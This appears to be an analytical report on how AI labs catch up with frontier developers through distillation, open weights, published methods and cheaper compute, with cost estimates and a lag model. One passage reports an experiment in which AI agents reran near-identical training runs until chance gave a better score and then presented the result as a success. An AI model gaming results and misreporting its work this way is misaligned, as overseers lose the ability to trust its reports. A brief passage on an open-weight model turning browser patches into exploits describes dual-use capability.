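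The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further than the agencies and said in September that companies that distil American models can never get ahead of them. Lambert had already given a counterexample from Anthropic's own models. Claude Sonnet, the medium-sized model, was for a time better than the larger Opus it had learned from, because Sonnet was newer and had excellent data. A student model can overtake its teacher if its developer adds something of its own, but distillation does not help a developer reach a level that no teacher has reached.

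The most direct way to measure how much a student model gains from a rival's outputs would be to train two copies of the same pre-trained model with equal compute, one using those outputs and the other using only the developer's own data, and then score both on new tests. A count of exchanges with the rival's model does not show how much the student improved. A company accused of distillation could run this comparison but has little reason to publish the result. Developers of fully open models could run it too.

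An effective block on access would provide a natural experiment. If followers rely mainly on distillation, their progress should slow noticeably within a generation of models, especially in skills that only one or two teacher models have, such as managing a long software job. If Lambert is right, the slowdown should be small and short. Mathematics would be a useful comparison, because so many models are now good at it that a follower could easily find another teacher model.

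Researchers can also check whether a student model's writing contains words and phrases that the teacher model uses unusually often. This kind of evidence suggests that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much to trust such evidence. It may show where some of the training text came from, but not how much that text improved the student model.

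On present evidence, distillation probably reduces the compute needed several-fold, and by more for narrow skills. That reduction would account for a substantial part of a tenfold yearly fall in the compute needed to match an old frontier model. It does not establish that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development, because the Chinese companies that use it also pre-train their own models and run their own reinforcement learning.

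### Countermeasures

Leading companies restrict who may use their models, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. A single request made for distillation can look the same as an ordinary customer's, so Anthropic looks for many similar requests across many accounts that concentrate on one valuable skill. It has also tightened identity checks and shares signs of distillation with other developers and cloud companies.

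Bans alone have a limited effect because new accounts soon replace the old ones. Anthropic announced its measures in February, but the NSA, CISA and the FBI allege that Moonshot later collected a significant amount of data from Fable 5, a model that did not exist until June. If the agencies are right, the measures did not stop distillation, though they may have made it slower or more expensive. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much data the followers would have collected without the measures.

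Hiding a model's reasoning reduces what a follower can learn from each answer. The customer sees the solution but not the thousands of tokens of work behind it, which are the most useful part for training a reasoning model. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning, and Lambert thinks it probably stopped for this reason. Academic researchers who had been using the reasoning also lost access to it. OpenAI hides its models' reasoning too, and the campaign it disrupted was an attempt to recover that reasoning, so followers evidently still want it and hiding it does not fully protect it.

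The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. Anthropic is developing safeguards with the same aim and wants them to leave ordinary customers unaffected. That will be difficult, because if a company mistakes an honest customer for a distiller, the customer gets worse answers without knowing it.

The surest defence is to give nobody outside the company access to a model, but the company then loses the income from selling that access. Lambert expects no leading company to stop selling access to developers, and thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible while they sell it. Lambert thinks restricting chips would do more, because tens of thousands of chips are much harder to obtain secretly than an account. Anthropic also thinks chip controls slow distillation, since a follower needs chips to use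 the outputs it collects. Account controls and hidden reasoning don't stop a follower from distilling an open-weight model, because it can run that model on its own chips and read everything the model produces.

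## Open weights, public datasets and published methods as help to followers

Followers get some help for free because developers release trained models, training data and descriptions of their methods. Even a company that keeps all of these secret shows that a product is possible when it launches one. Each form of help removes a different cost of replication.

| Form of help | Cost it removes | Cost that remains |
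|---|---|---|
| Open-weight base model | Pre-training and the experiments behind it | Further training, running the model |
| Public dataset | Collecting, filtering and generating text | Training compute |
| Published method | Most of the experiments that led to it | Making it work in the follower's own system |
| News that something works | The risk of paying for a dead end | Finding the method |

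### A coding model on a Chinese base

In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2. Users soon noticed references to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi as the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026).

According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose its base model by comparing candidates on how well they predicted its own code, how much they knew about programming and how efficiently they ran. It picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them per token. Cursor then continued the pre-training on mostly code and finished with reinforcement learning on software tasks that closely imitated real sessions with its tool.

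Cursor's Composer 2 model scored 61.3 on CursorBench, a set of tasks from the company's own engineers' working sessions. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6, 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 44.2 for Cursor's previous model. Cursor wrote the test and trained the model for the same kind of work, so the scores are good evidence only about Cursor's product.

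About a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base, according to a statement by a Cursor vice-president that eWeek reported. A rough calculation turns that into money. If Moonshot pre-trained Kimi on 18 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did for Qwen2.5-72B, the pre-training took

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

or nearly $8 million at the prices behind the earlier $22 million run. Cursor would have spent about three times as much compute on its own training.

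The saving on research was probably larger. If final runs take the same share of research compute as at MiniMax and Z.ai, an $8 million run would be part of a research programme costing $35 million to $65 million, though those shares cover all of the two companies' work, not just pre-training.

Cursor also used an open-weight model to make its experiments cheaper. To test whether more pre-training on code would help later, it trained copies of a small Qwen model on three different amounts of code, then put each through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after pre-training also earned higher rewards.

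Open-weight models save their users money after training too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, developers have increased the amount of training text per active parameter 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models use about 20 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The original developer pays more for training than it needs to for a given capability, but the resulting model is smaller and cheaper for everyone to run.

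The help can come with conditions. Kimi K2.5's licence requires any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot described Cursor's access to the model as part of an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, which hosts models.

### Data that someone else has prepared

Most open-weight releases leave out the training data. The Allen Institute for AI made Olmo 3 fully open by publishing the training data and code along with the parameters. A follower can start from the finished dataset without crawling the web, testing filters or generating synthetic examples.

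At $2 per GPU-hour, the Olmo 3 team's synthetic text cost $2 million for every million GPU-hours spent generating it. A follower can download the text without paying that cost. Stronger models wrote part of the text, so the follower also gets some of the benefit of distillation without sending requests to a rival.

A follower that uses a public dataset instead of open weights has to pay for the whole training run, although good data makes the run cheaper. But it can choose the size and design of its model. When Cursor built on Kimi's open weights, it had to accept the model's trillion parameters and whatever Moonshot had trained into it. A developer that starts from Olmo 3's data can train a model small enough for a laptop, or remove material it does not want the model to learn.

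### Methods that anyone can read

DeepSeek has published two methods that other developers use widely. One of them, multi-head latent attention (MLA), reduces the memory a Transformer needs to generate text. A Transformer stores a set of numbers for every earlier token to avoid recalculating them, and in a long text these can fill a chip's memory. An earlier remedy saved memory by making different parts of the attention mechanism share the same stored numbers, but it made the model worse. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits a series of later designs, ending with MLA, with recovering most of the lost quality while keeping memory use low. MLA stores a compressed version of the numbers and reconstructs what it needs. Moonshot adopted MLA for the Kimi K2 family, so Cursor got DeepSeek's method along with Moonshot's model.

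DeepSeek's other method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), makes reinforcement learning cheaper. The training procedure needs to know whether an attempt was better or worse than expected, and developers often trained a second model to estimate what to expect. GRPO does without the second model. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets an advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

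where r_i is the reward for attempt i, and mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

Other researchers found faults in GRPO and published a corrected version, Dr. GRPO. Cursor took both the method and the correction from these published papers. One fault is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose three attempts earn a reward of 1 and the fourth is wrong and earns 0. The advantages are 0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for the wrong one. Now suppose all four are correct, but the fourth earns 0.98 for slight clumsiness. The advantages are the same, so training punishes a small flaw in style as heavily as a complete failure. Without the division, the clumsy attempt's advantage is only −0.015, compared with −0.75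 for the wrong one.

Cursor still had to run experiments. Researchers disagreed, for example, about whether to ignore attempts that run past the maximum length. Cursor tried ignoring them at small scale, saw no benefit and kept them in. A published result narrows the list of things to test, but a follower with a different model and different tasks cannot assume that it will carry over.

The NanoGPT speedrun suggests how much a newcomer can save by using published methods. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. At $2 per chip-hour, the cost fell from $12 to 38 cents. Each record is published with its code, so the next contestant starts from the fastest known method. METR (2026),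 a group that evaluates AI systems, found that the early records came mostly from changes to the model's design, the middle ones from changes to attention and from splitting work across chips, and many of the later ones from better optimisers and faster low-level code.

In a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps, Prime Intellect found that a well-tuned standard recipe needed 3,290 steps, while the latest record claim was 2,600. If that claim holds up, anyone who reads the published method can skip about a fifth of the training. Methods that work on such small models often fail on large ones, but some work on both. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, an optimiser that first became known through the speedrun.

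### Knowing that it can be done

A leader that publishes nothing still helps its followers by showing that a result is possible. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and has a one in four chance of working, so that a company would spend an average of $40 million for each success. If a rival's launch raises the chance to one in two, the average falls to $20 million, even if the follower learns nothing about how the rival did it. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first had done it.

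In late 2020 DeepMind showed that AlphaFold 2 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins far better than earlier methods. Within seven months, a small academic team had come close with a system called RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of DeepMind's approach, including that it used attention and went directly from the sequences of related proteins to a finished structure. They did not know the detailed architecture, loss functions or training tricks, because DeepMind did not publish its paper until 15 July 2021, the same day they published theirs.

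RoseTTAFold averaged about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90% on a common measure of how closely a predicted shape matches the real one. The academics trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 chips, or about 43,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI estimates that this took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half of what AlphaFold 2 needed, but suspects that AlphaFold 2 was more efficient once accuracy is taken into account. Besides the outline of DeepMind's method, the academics had the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that DeepMind had also used for training. They lacked the details of the method, and this may well account for much of the ten-point gap in accuracy.

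Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 without publishing its training method. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. By the end of March 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was slightly ahead of the full o1, with 144.6 against 142.7 on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic is also rumoured to have reproduced the technique within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

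These dates make copying look a little faster than it was, because OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. Some followers had also started before September. DeepSeek already had a suitable method in GRPO, which it had described in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview came out. OpenAI's success gave DeepSeek and others a strong reason to put more people and chips into the same line of work.

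### An attempt to reinvent a published method

If a useful method stays secret, a follower has to reinvent it or find something as good. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave this task to AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, using 3,000 GPU-hours (about $6,000 at $2 an hour) and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

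On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Even Sol's gain seems to have come from older methods it had already learned. Both agents also repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up their work as a success.

Knowledge of SDPO helped the agents, but none matched the original result, even when the researchers supplied the text of the paper. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the paper, got the best score by rebuilding part of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments.

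The experiment suggests that a good published method can be worth much more to a follower than several thousand dollars of automated search. It also suggests that using a published method takes a good deal of work, and a follower that relies on agents would still need people who can get the method running and check whether a reported gain is real.

Epoch AI's comparison cannot show how much publication saves followers, however. It covers only one method and a few agents, and it leaves out what SDPO's inventors spent, including on ideas that failed. Epoch AI also chose SDPO after it had succeeded. Human researchers with the same budget and instructions might usually fail too, since most research ideas never become a method worth publishing. Unlike the agents, a real follower would also learn from a leader's product that a better method exists and how well it works.

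Agents have done better at improving public code. AI agents share credit with humans for four of the 77 speedrun records. METR calls these contributions relatively shallow. For example, one agent merged several steps of a calculation, and another improved how the code used the chip's memory. Such work builds on published methods.

### Releases depend on company decisions

A developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. If it stops releasing models, followers keep the capability levels they have but lose the help they expected in reaching the next levels.

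Several companies have changed their policies on open models. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of them. Meta later reportedly discussed dropping the open release of its largest Llama 4 model and planned to keep its next generation closed. By April 2026 it was saying it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba releases most of its models openly but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. With ERNIE 4.5, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek as a reason. Epoch AI expects such choices to depend on government strategy, chief executives' beliefs and business interests.

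Followers therefore cannot rely on any one supplier. Cursor could use Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had released it, but Moonshot decides anew for each successor, including Kimi K3, what to release and on what terms. New suppliers do appear. Mistral, a French company, released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, presented as an American alternative to Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%. A follower that starts from Ergo saves on pre-training but still has to close that gap itself.

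Leaders also read what others publish. If a new method halves the compute needed for any given capability, a follower with 10^24 FLOP can do what used to take 2 × 10^24, and a leader with 10^25 can do what used to take 2 × 10^25. Replicating an old capability then costs half as much, but the leader still has ten times the follower's compute. Researchers also take know-how with them when they move from leading companies to smaller ones, or from universities to the leaders.

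An economic study cited by Epoch AI estimated that a 10% increase in research spending by firms with similar technology raised a company's own market value by 2 to 3%. That is a substantial benefit, but market value is a poor proxy for compute, and the result is not evidence that borrowed knowledge could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

### Using a model and building one

People who only want to use a capability can run an open-weight model instead of training their own. Epoch AI's researchers gave Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 a set of security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker could do the same without knowing how to train a model. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were on average about four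 months behind the closed frontier. People who only used these models got an older capability cheaply but had no means of going beyond it.

Cursor started out between the two groups, able to improve a base model but dependent on others to supply it. Composer 2.5, which followed in May 2026, used the same recipe as Composer 2, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. It also used the same Kimi base, but Cursor's own training now made up 85% of the compute, as Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) reports. Since the base had not changed, Cursor must have nearly doubled its own training compute, from about three times the amount used to train Kimi to almost six times.

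By then a shortage of compute was holding Cursor back, the company said when it announced a partnership with SpaceX, which owns a very large stock of AI chips. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Cursor (2026). Cursor also began training a model from scratch with 10 to 20 times as much compute as its earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform*. If that comparison is with Composer 2.5, Kimi's entire pre-training would be only about 1% of the new model's compute. The open base had let Cursor sell a competitive coding model within months, but it could supply almost none of the compute for a model of the size Cursor wanted next.

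## Whether catching up is cheaper than leading

Followers get so much help that many people think catching up is generally cheaper than leading. The argument has four premises:

1. The leader pays for exploration that a follower can skip.
2. A follower can use the leader's outputs and methods.
3. The leader cannot use the follower's outputs and methods to the same extent.
4. These savings exceed the leader's advantages in compute, talent and revenue.

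People draw two conclusions from this. The weaker one is that a follower can reach a level the leader has already passed for less than the leader paid. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support it, and the steep yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability makes it true in most cases even without them. The stronger conclusion, that a follower can catch up with a still-advancing leader on a smaller budget, requires all four premises.

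### How much exploration followers skip

About a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute went to final training runs. A follower that paid only for identical final runs would therefore spend a tenth as much. The final-run shares that Denain and Wu calculated for MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) suggest that real followers avoid far less of the other spending. The last column of the table shows what each company's research compute would cost, relative to OpenAI's, if all of them spent the same amount on final runs.

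| | Share spent on final runs | Other research compute per dollar of final runs | Total cost for the same final runs (OpenAI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.6% | $9.40 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 12.3% | $7.10 | 0.78 |
| MiniMax | 22.6% | $3.40 | 0.42 |
| MiniMax, without video models in the final runs | 12.2% | $7.20 | 0.79 |

MiniMax appears twice because one video model, Hailuo 02, may account for about 40% of the compute in the company's final runs. The last row is a lower bound on the share for MiniMax's other models, since the total still includes the company's spending on video research. On these figures, a follower saves between 21% and 58%, though the error bars on each share are wide.

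OpenAI's share also depends heavily on one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges puts the run at about $390 million, out of roughly $480 million for all of OpenAI's final runs that year. GPT-5 needed a smaller final run, yet OpenAI's research compute budget rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The leader's spending on exploration was therefore probably growing, both in dollars and relative to final runs.

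The ratio of spending on experiments to spending on final runs could understate how much followers save. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute over a year, about one twenty-third of OpenAI's $5 billion. If learning from the leaders let Z.ai make do with smaller experiments as well as smaller final runs, its total bill would fall while the ratio stayed the same. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not eliminated their research costs. But nobody knows how much more they would have spent with no leader to learn from.

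### The compute behind o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The usual example of catching up with less compute is DeepSeek-R1, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the estimate for OpenAI's o1. The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training added little compute. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so GPT-4o alone could have taken 2.5 to 12.5 times as much compute as R1.

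Most of the compute behind both o1 and R1 went into pre-training their base models, before any reasoning training. The comparison therefore mainly shows that DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1, was cheaper to train than GPT-4o. DeepSeek's efficient design, which did not come from o1, explains much of that difference. OpenAI could build a cheap reasoning model too. Its o1-mini, released alongside o1-preview, probably started from GPT-4o mini, which Epoch AI estimates took 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP to train, a range that includes R1's training compute.

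Premise 1 depends on how the cost of discovering how to train a reasoning model compares with the cost of rediscovering it after OpenAI had shown that it worked. Neither OpenAI nor DeepSeek has published its figure. DeepSeek's speed suggests that rediscovery was cheap, but GRPO had given the company a head start.

### Three routes for developers with less compute

Ho asks how a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute might make up the difference. It could invent better methods faster than the leader does, copy the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. For each route, Ho asks whether it would help the follower much more than the leader. An improvement that both adopt leaves the tenfold gap unchanged, but one that makes only the follower four times as efficient shrinks the effective gap to 2.5-fold.

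A shortage of compute can push a lab to invent faster. Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, said the company had to concentrate on fundamental research and efficiency because it could not simply scale up, Fortune reported. Ho adds that a leader may prefer proven recipes because a failed gamble on a huge training run costs it more. But testing whether a method works at scale takes compute, and some of the best methods save more in larger runs. Leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. After adjusting for living costs, pay at the two American labs is still about twice as high.

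Ho also offers historical evidence: Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, as Ho concedes, these discoveries may not have required much compute. Still, they give no reason to expect followers to invent more than leaders.

Leaders copy methods from followers too. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* traces the attention method in Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Gated Delta Networks, a late-2024 design that academic researchers did much to develop. By mid-2026 Alibaba was using a related design, and so was Nvidia, which does not lack compute, in its Nemotron models. Premise 3 therefore fails for methods that followers publish, though it holds better for methods that leaders keep secret.

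Followers do have an advantage because they share work with each other. In *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, the newsletter writer aiproem gives a second-hand account in which DeepSeek openly releases a strong base model and other Chinese companies close the rest of the gap through post-training. This can't be true of all Chinese AI companies, since Moonshot and Alibaba pre-train large models of their own. Where it applies, several followers use one company's pre-training, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each pay for their own.

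Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, does favor developers who are catching up, because a weaker model gains more from a stronger model's outputs than the reverse. Even so, Ho doubts that a several-fold saving from distillation would close a tenfold gap.

Followers also have to wait for the saving. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations had access from 7 April. The public had no model of that class until Fable 5 in June. For three and a half months, Anthropic could use its strongest model to write code and training data while most followers had no access to it. Ho expects the use of AI in AI research to matter more in the next few years, and this use favours whoever has the best model and the most chips to run it on.

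Ho concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, although a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that. This conclusion is about competing at the frontier, and followers could still reach last year's level very cheaply.

### How large the leaders' advantage is

OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing faster, at about 4× a year, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

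Not all of this goes into better models. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers. Followers have had fewer customers to serve, so they could put a larger share into research, as Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects. Research took 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, 79% of MiniMax's and 95% of Z.ai's. A follower with a tenth of Anthropic's total compute would have had roughly an eighth of Anthropic's research compute at MiniMax's share, or a sixth at Z.ai's.

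If distillation then made the follower four times as efficient, the remaining gap would be less than twofold, and good research could plausibly close it. That is a stronger case than Ho allows for. But the real gap was often much wider than tenfold. OpenAI's $5 billion of research compute was 23 times Z.ai's and about 35 times MiniMax's. The same fourfold gain would have left Z.ai with about a sixth of OpenAI's effective research compute and MiniMax with about a ninth.

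Followers benefit from having fewer customers to serve, but this also leaves them with less revenue to buy the next generation of chips. The benefit disappears when a follower succeeds and attracts more customers. After releasing K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it could not serve them all.

A follower could instead weaken the leaders by taking their revenue. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they reduce what frontier companies can earn and therefore invest. Lambert agrees that they have this effect but doubts that it is strong enough to bring down OpenAI or Anthropic.

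Copying a frontier model saves research costs but doesn't reduce the cost of running the finished model. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* (Thompson, 2026) puts this distinction at the centre of the debate. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $30, but K3 uses more tokens per answer. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports Artificial Analysis's finding that an average task cost $0.94 on K3 and $1.04 on Sol. A discount of about 10% gives customers little reason to leave a better model.

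### The case of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot, which has about 300 employees, released its K3 model days after the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in July 2026 that Chinese companies were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and first in a public contest for building web pages.

K3 is the best evidence against Ho's position since April. Lambert thinks Moonshot built it with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic, and that distillation contributed at most a small amount. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, also thought distillation alone could not explain the results. Lambert's explanation includes premise 1 almost word for word. He says American companies put effort into large steps forward while Chinese companies concentrate on catching up, and "this catch-up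 is cheaper." Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said a small, very talented team made up for much of Moonshot's shortage of compute.

Google and Meta strengthen Lambert's case. Both have far more money and chips than Moonshot, yet in July their models did worse than Moonshot's on public tests, so a large compute budget is not enough to put a developer at the frontier. But Ho claims that a large budget is necessary, and to test that we would need to know what it took to make K3.

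Moonshot did not disclose how many chips it used, how many tokens it trained on or how many chip-hours the training took, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*. The same article gives the number of parameters K3 uses per token as 104.2 billion, which permits a rough calculation. Every 16 trillion tokens would have taken

6 × (104.2 × 10^9) × (16 × 10^12) ≈ 10^25 FLOP,

or about $22 million at the earlier prices. Even 50 trillion tokens would have cost only about $70 million. That is less than a fifth of the central estimate for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025, though it leaves out post-training and every experiment. As a demonstration that an old level becomes cheap to reach, K3 is impressive.

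K3 is weaker evidence that better methods can replace compute. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that better architecture, data and training recipes made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. But K3 also uses 3.3 times as many parameters for each token as the K2 family. If Moonshot trained both on the same number of tokens, K3 had about eight times K2's effective compute, and added compute contributed more to that increase than efficiency did. Patel notes that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, so some of the added compute may have come from abroad.

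K3 did not match the leading models either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* that its preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. He judged K3 to be further behind in pre-training, which depends most on compute, than in post-training, where a follower can learn from a rival's outputs, as Ho's analysis would predict. Lambert's view that K3 makes an outright Chinese lead more likely is still reasonable, because the model shows that a follower can build a very large model competently with limited resources. But it does not show that the followers' savings outweigh the leaders' resources. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American.

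### A past level and a moving leader

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion to reach one level of capability and then $3 billion to reach the next. A follower reaches the first level a year later for $100 million, a tenth of the price, but by then the leader has a better system. If the follower tried to reach the second level on the same day as the leader, it could not study the leader's second-level product or train on its outputs, because neither would exist yet. The savings from copying therefore shrink as the follower gets closer to the leader and disappear when it catches up.

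scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured both distances for K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Looking backwards, American models had reached K3's level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. Looking forwards, Moonshot's trend would take it to the estimated level of Mythos Preview in late December 2026, about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced that model. The forward figure is a projection towards a score that is itself an estimate, so it could easily be out by a month or two. By November, in any case, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were at the top of the index.

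EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newer model took 93 days to match a level that a closed American model had reached, but still trails the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index.

Policy arguments often infer from the fast spread of AI capabilities that a lead will be short. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries should not give up safety rules for a lead in AI because the lead would disappear within months. The paper cites the quick spread of capabilities and a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese systems from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. When capabilities spread this quickly, no single one stays exclusive for long, but a country could still lead for years by always having the next one first. Whether a lead of a few months is worth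 much is a separate question.

Cheap catching up can still help a follower overtake the leader. The follower can spend the money it saved on the earlier stages on an idea of its own once it is near the frontier. Ho and Lambert both make this point. But the last step, getting ahead of the leader, costs more than copying.

### What economists found about imitation

Economists have studied the same problem in older industries. In *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected data from American firms on 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, and compared the cost of developing and introducing each one with a rival's cost of bringing out an imitation. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, it cost at least as much as the original innovation, usually because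 the innovator had specialised know-how that its rivals lacked.

The average saving of 35% found by Mansfield and colleagues falls within the range of 21% to 58% implied by the spending of Z.ai and MiniMax. The figures are not strictly comparable, since Mansfield and colleagues also counted the cost of factories and of launching the product. But the saving is modest for a similar reason in both cases. An imitator that knows exactly what it wants to make still has to work out how to make it, with its own staff and equipment.

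The comparison becomes weaker the longer a follower waits. Waiting a year makes a chemical only a little easier to copy, but the compute needed for a fixed AI capability falls several-fold in that time, even if the follower learns nothing from the leader. An AI follower that waits can therefore save far more than 35% on an old capability. Distillation also has no close counterpart among the 48 products, because a drug does not produce instructions for making a similar drug.

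In *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (1997), Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin model a leading country that keeps inventing and a follower that copies because copying costs less. Copying becomes more expensive as the follower uses up the ideas that are easiest to copy, so a follower that starts far behind grows quickly and then slows down. In the long run, it typically grows at the leader's rate but remains behind.

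A simplified version with invented numbers applies this to a tenfold gap in budgets. Inventing an idea costs $100 million, and copying one costs $100 million times the fraction of the leader's ideas that the follower already has. A leader with $1 billion a year adds ten ideas a year. A follower with $100 million a year eventually settles at about 32% of the leader's total, where each copy costs $32 million and the follower can afford about three a year. Without copying, it would settle at 10%. Copying therefore reduces a tenfold disadvantage to about threefold, much as Ho expects distillation to do. To catch up completely, the follower would need a budget as large as the leader's, because copying the last idea costs as much as inventing it.

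The model fits AI to the extent that the newest advances are the hardest to copy. Secrecy and delayed releases make copying more expensive near the frontier. Reasoning models are an exception, because several followers reproduced the most important new idea of 2024 within months.

The model also assumes that a country that has copied an idea can use it as well as the inventor can. This omits a major constraint in AI, where a developer may understand a leader's method completely and still lack the chips to apply it at the leader's scale.

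## A simple model of follower lag from budgets and falling costs

A follower with less money than the leader can still reach the leader's present level once the cost of doing so falls within its budget. The wait depends on the size of that budget and how fast the cost falls. The following model leaves out almost everything else, so it is an illustration, not a forecast.

Suppose a leader first reaches a capability level at cost C, and the cost of reaching that level then falls by a factor A each year. After t years the cost is C / A^t. On the day the leader gets there, the follower can spend a fraction f of C. Its budget grows by a factor B each year, so after t years it can spend f·C·B^t. The follower reaches the level when its budget equals the cost:

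f·C·B^t = C / A^t

C cancels out, leaving (A·B)^t = 1/f. Taking logarithms gives the lag in years:

lag = ln(1/f) / (ln A + ln B)

The table applies this to a follower that starts with a tenth of the leader's budget. The values of A range from the older estimate for pre-training to the highest average that the MIRI Technical Governance Team calculated.

| Yearly fall in cost (A) | Lag with a fixed budget (B = 1) | Lag with a budget that triples each year (B = 3) |
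|---|---|---|
| 3× | 25 months | 13 months |
| 10× | 12 months | 8 months |
| 20× | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60× | 7 months | 5 months |

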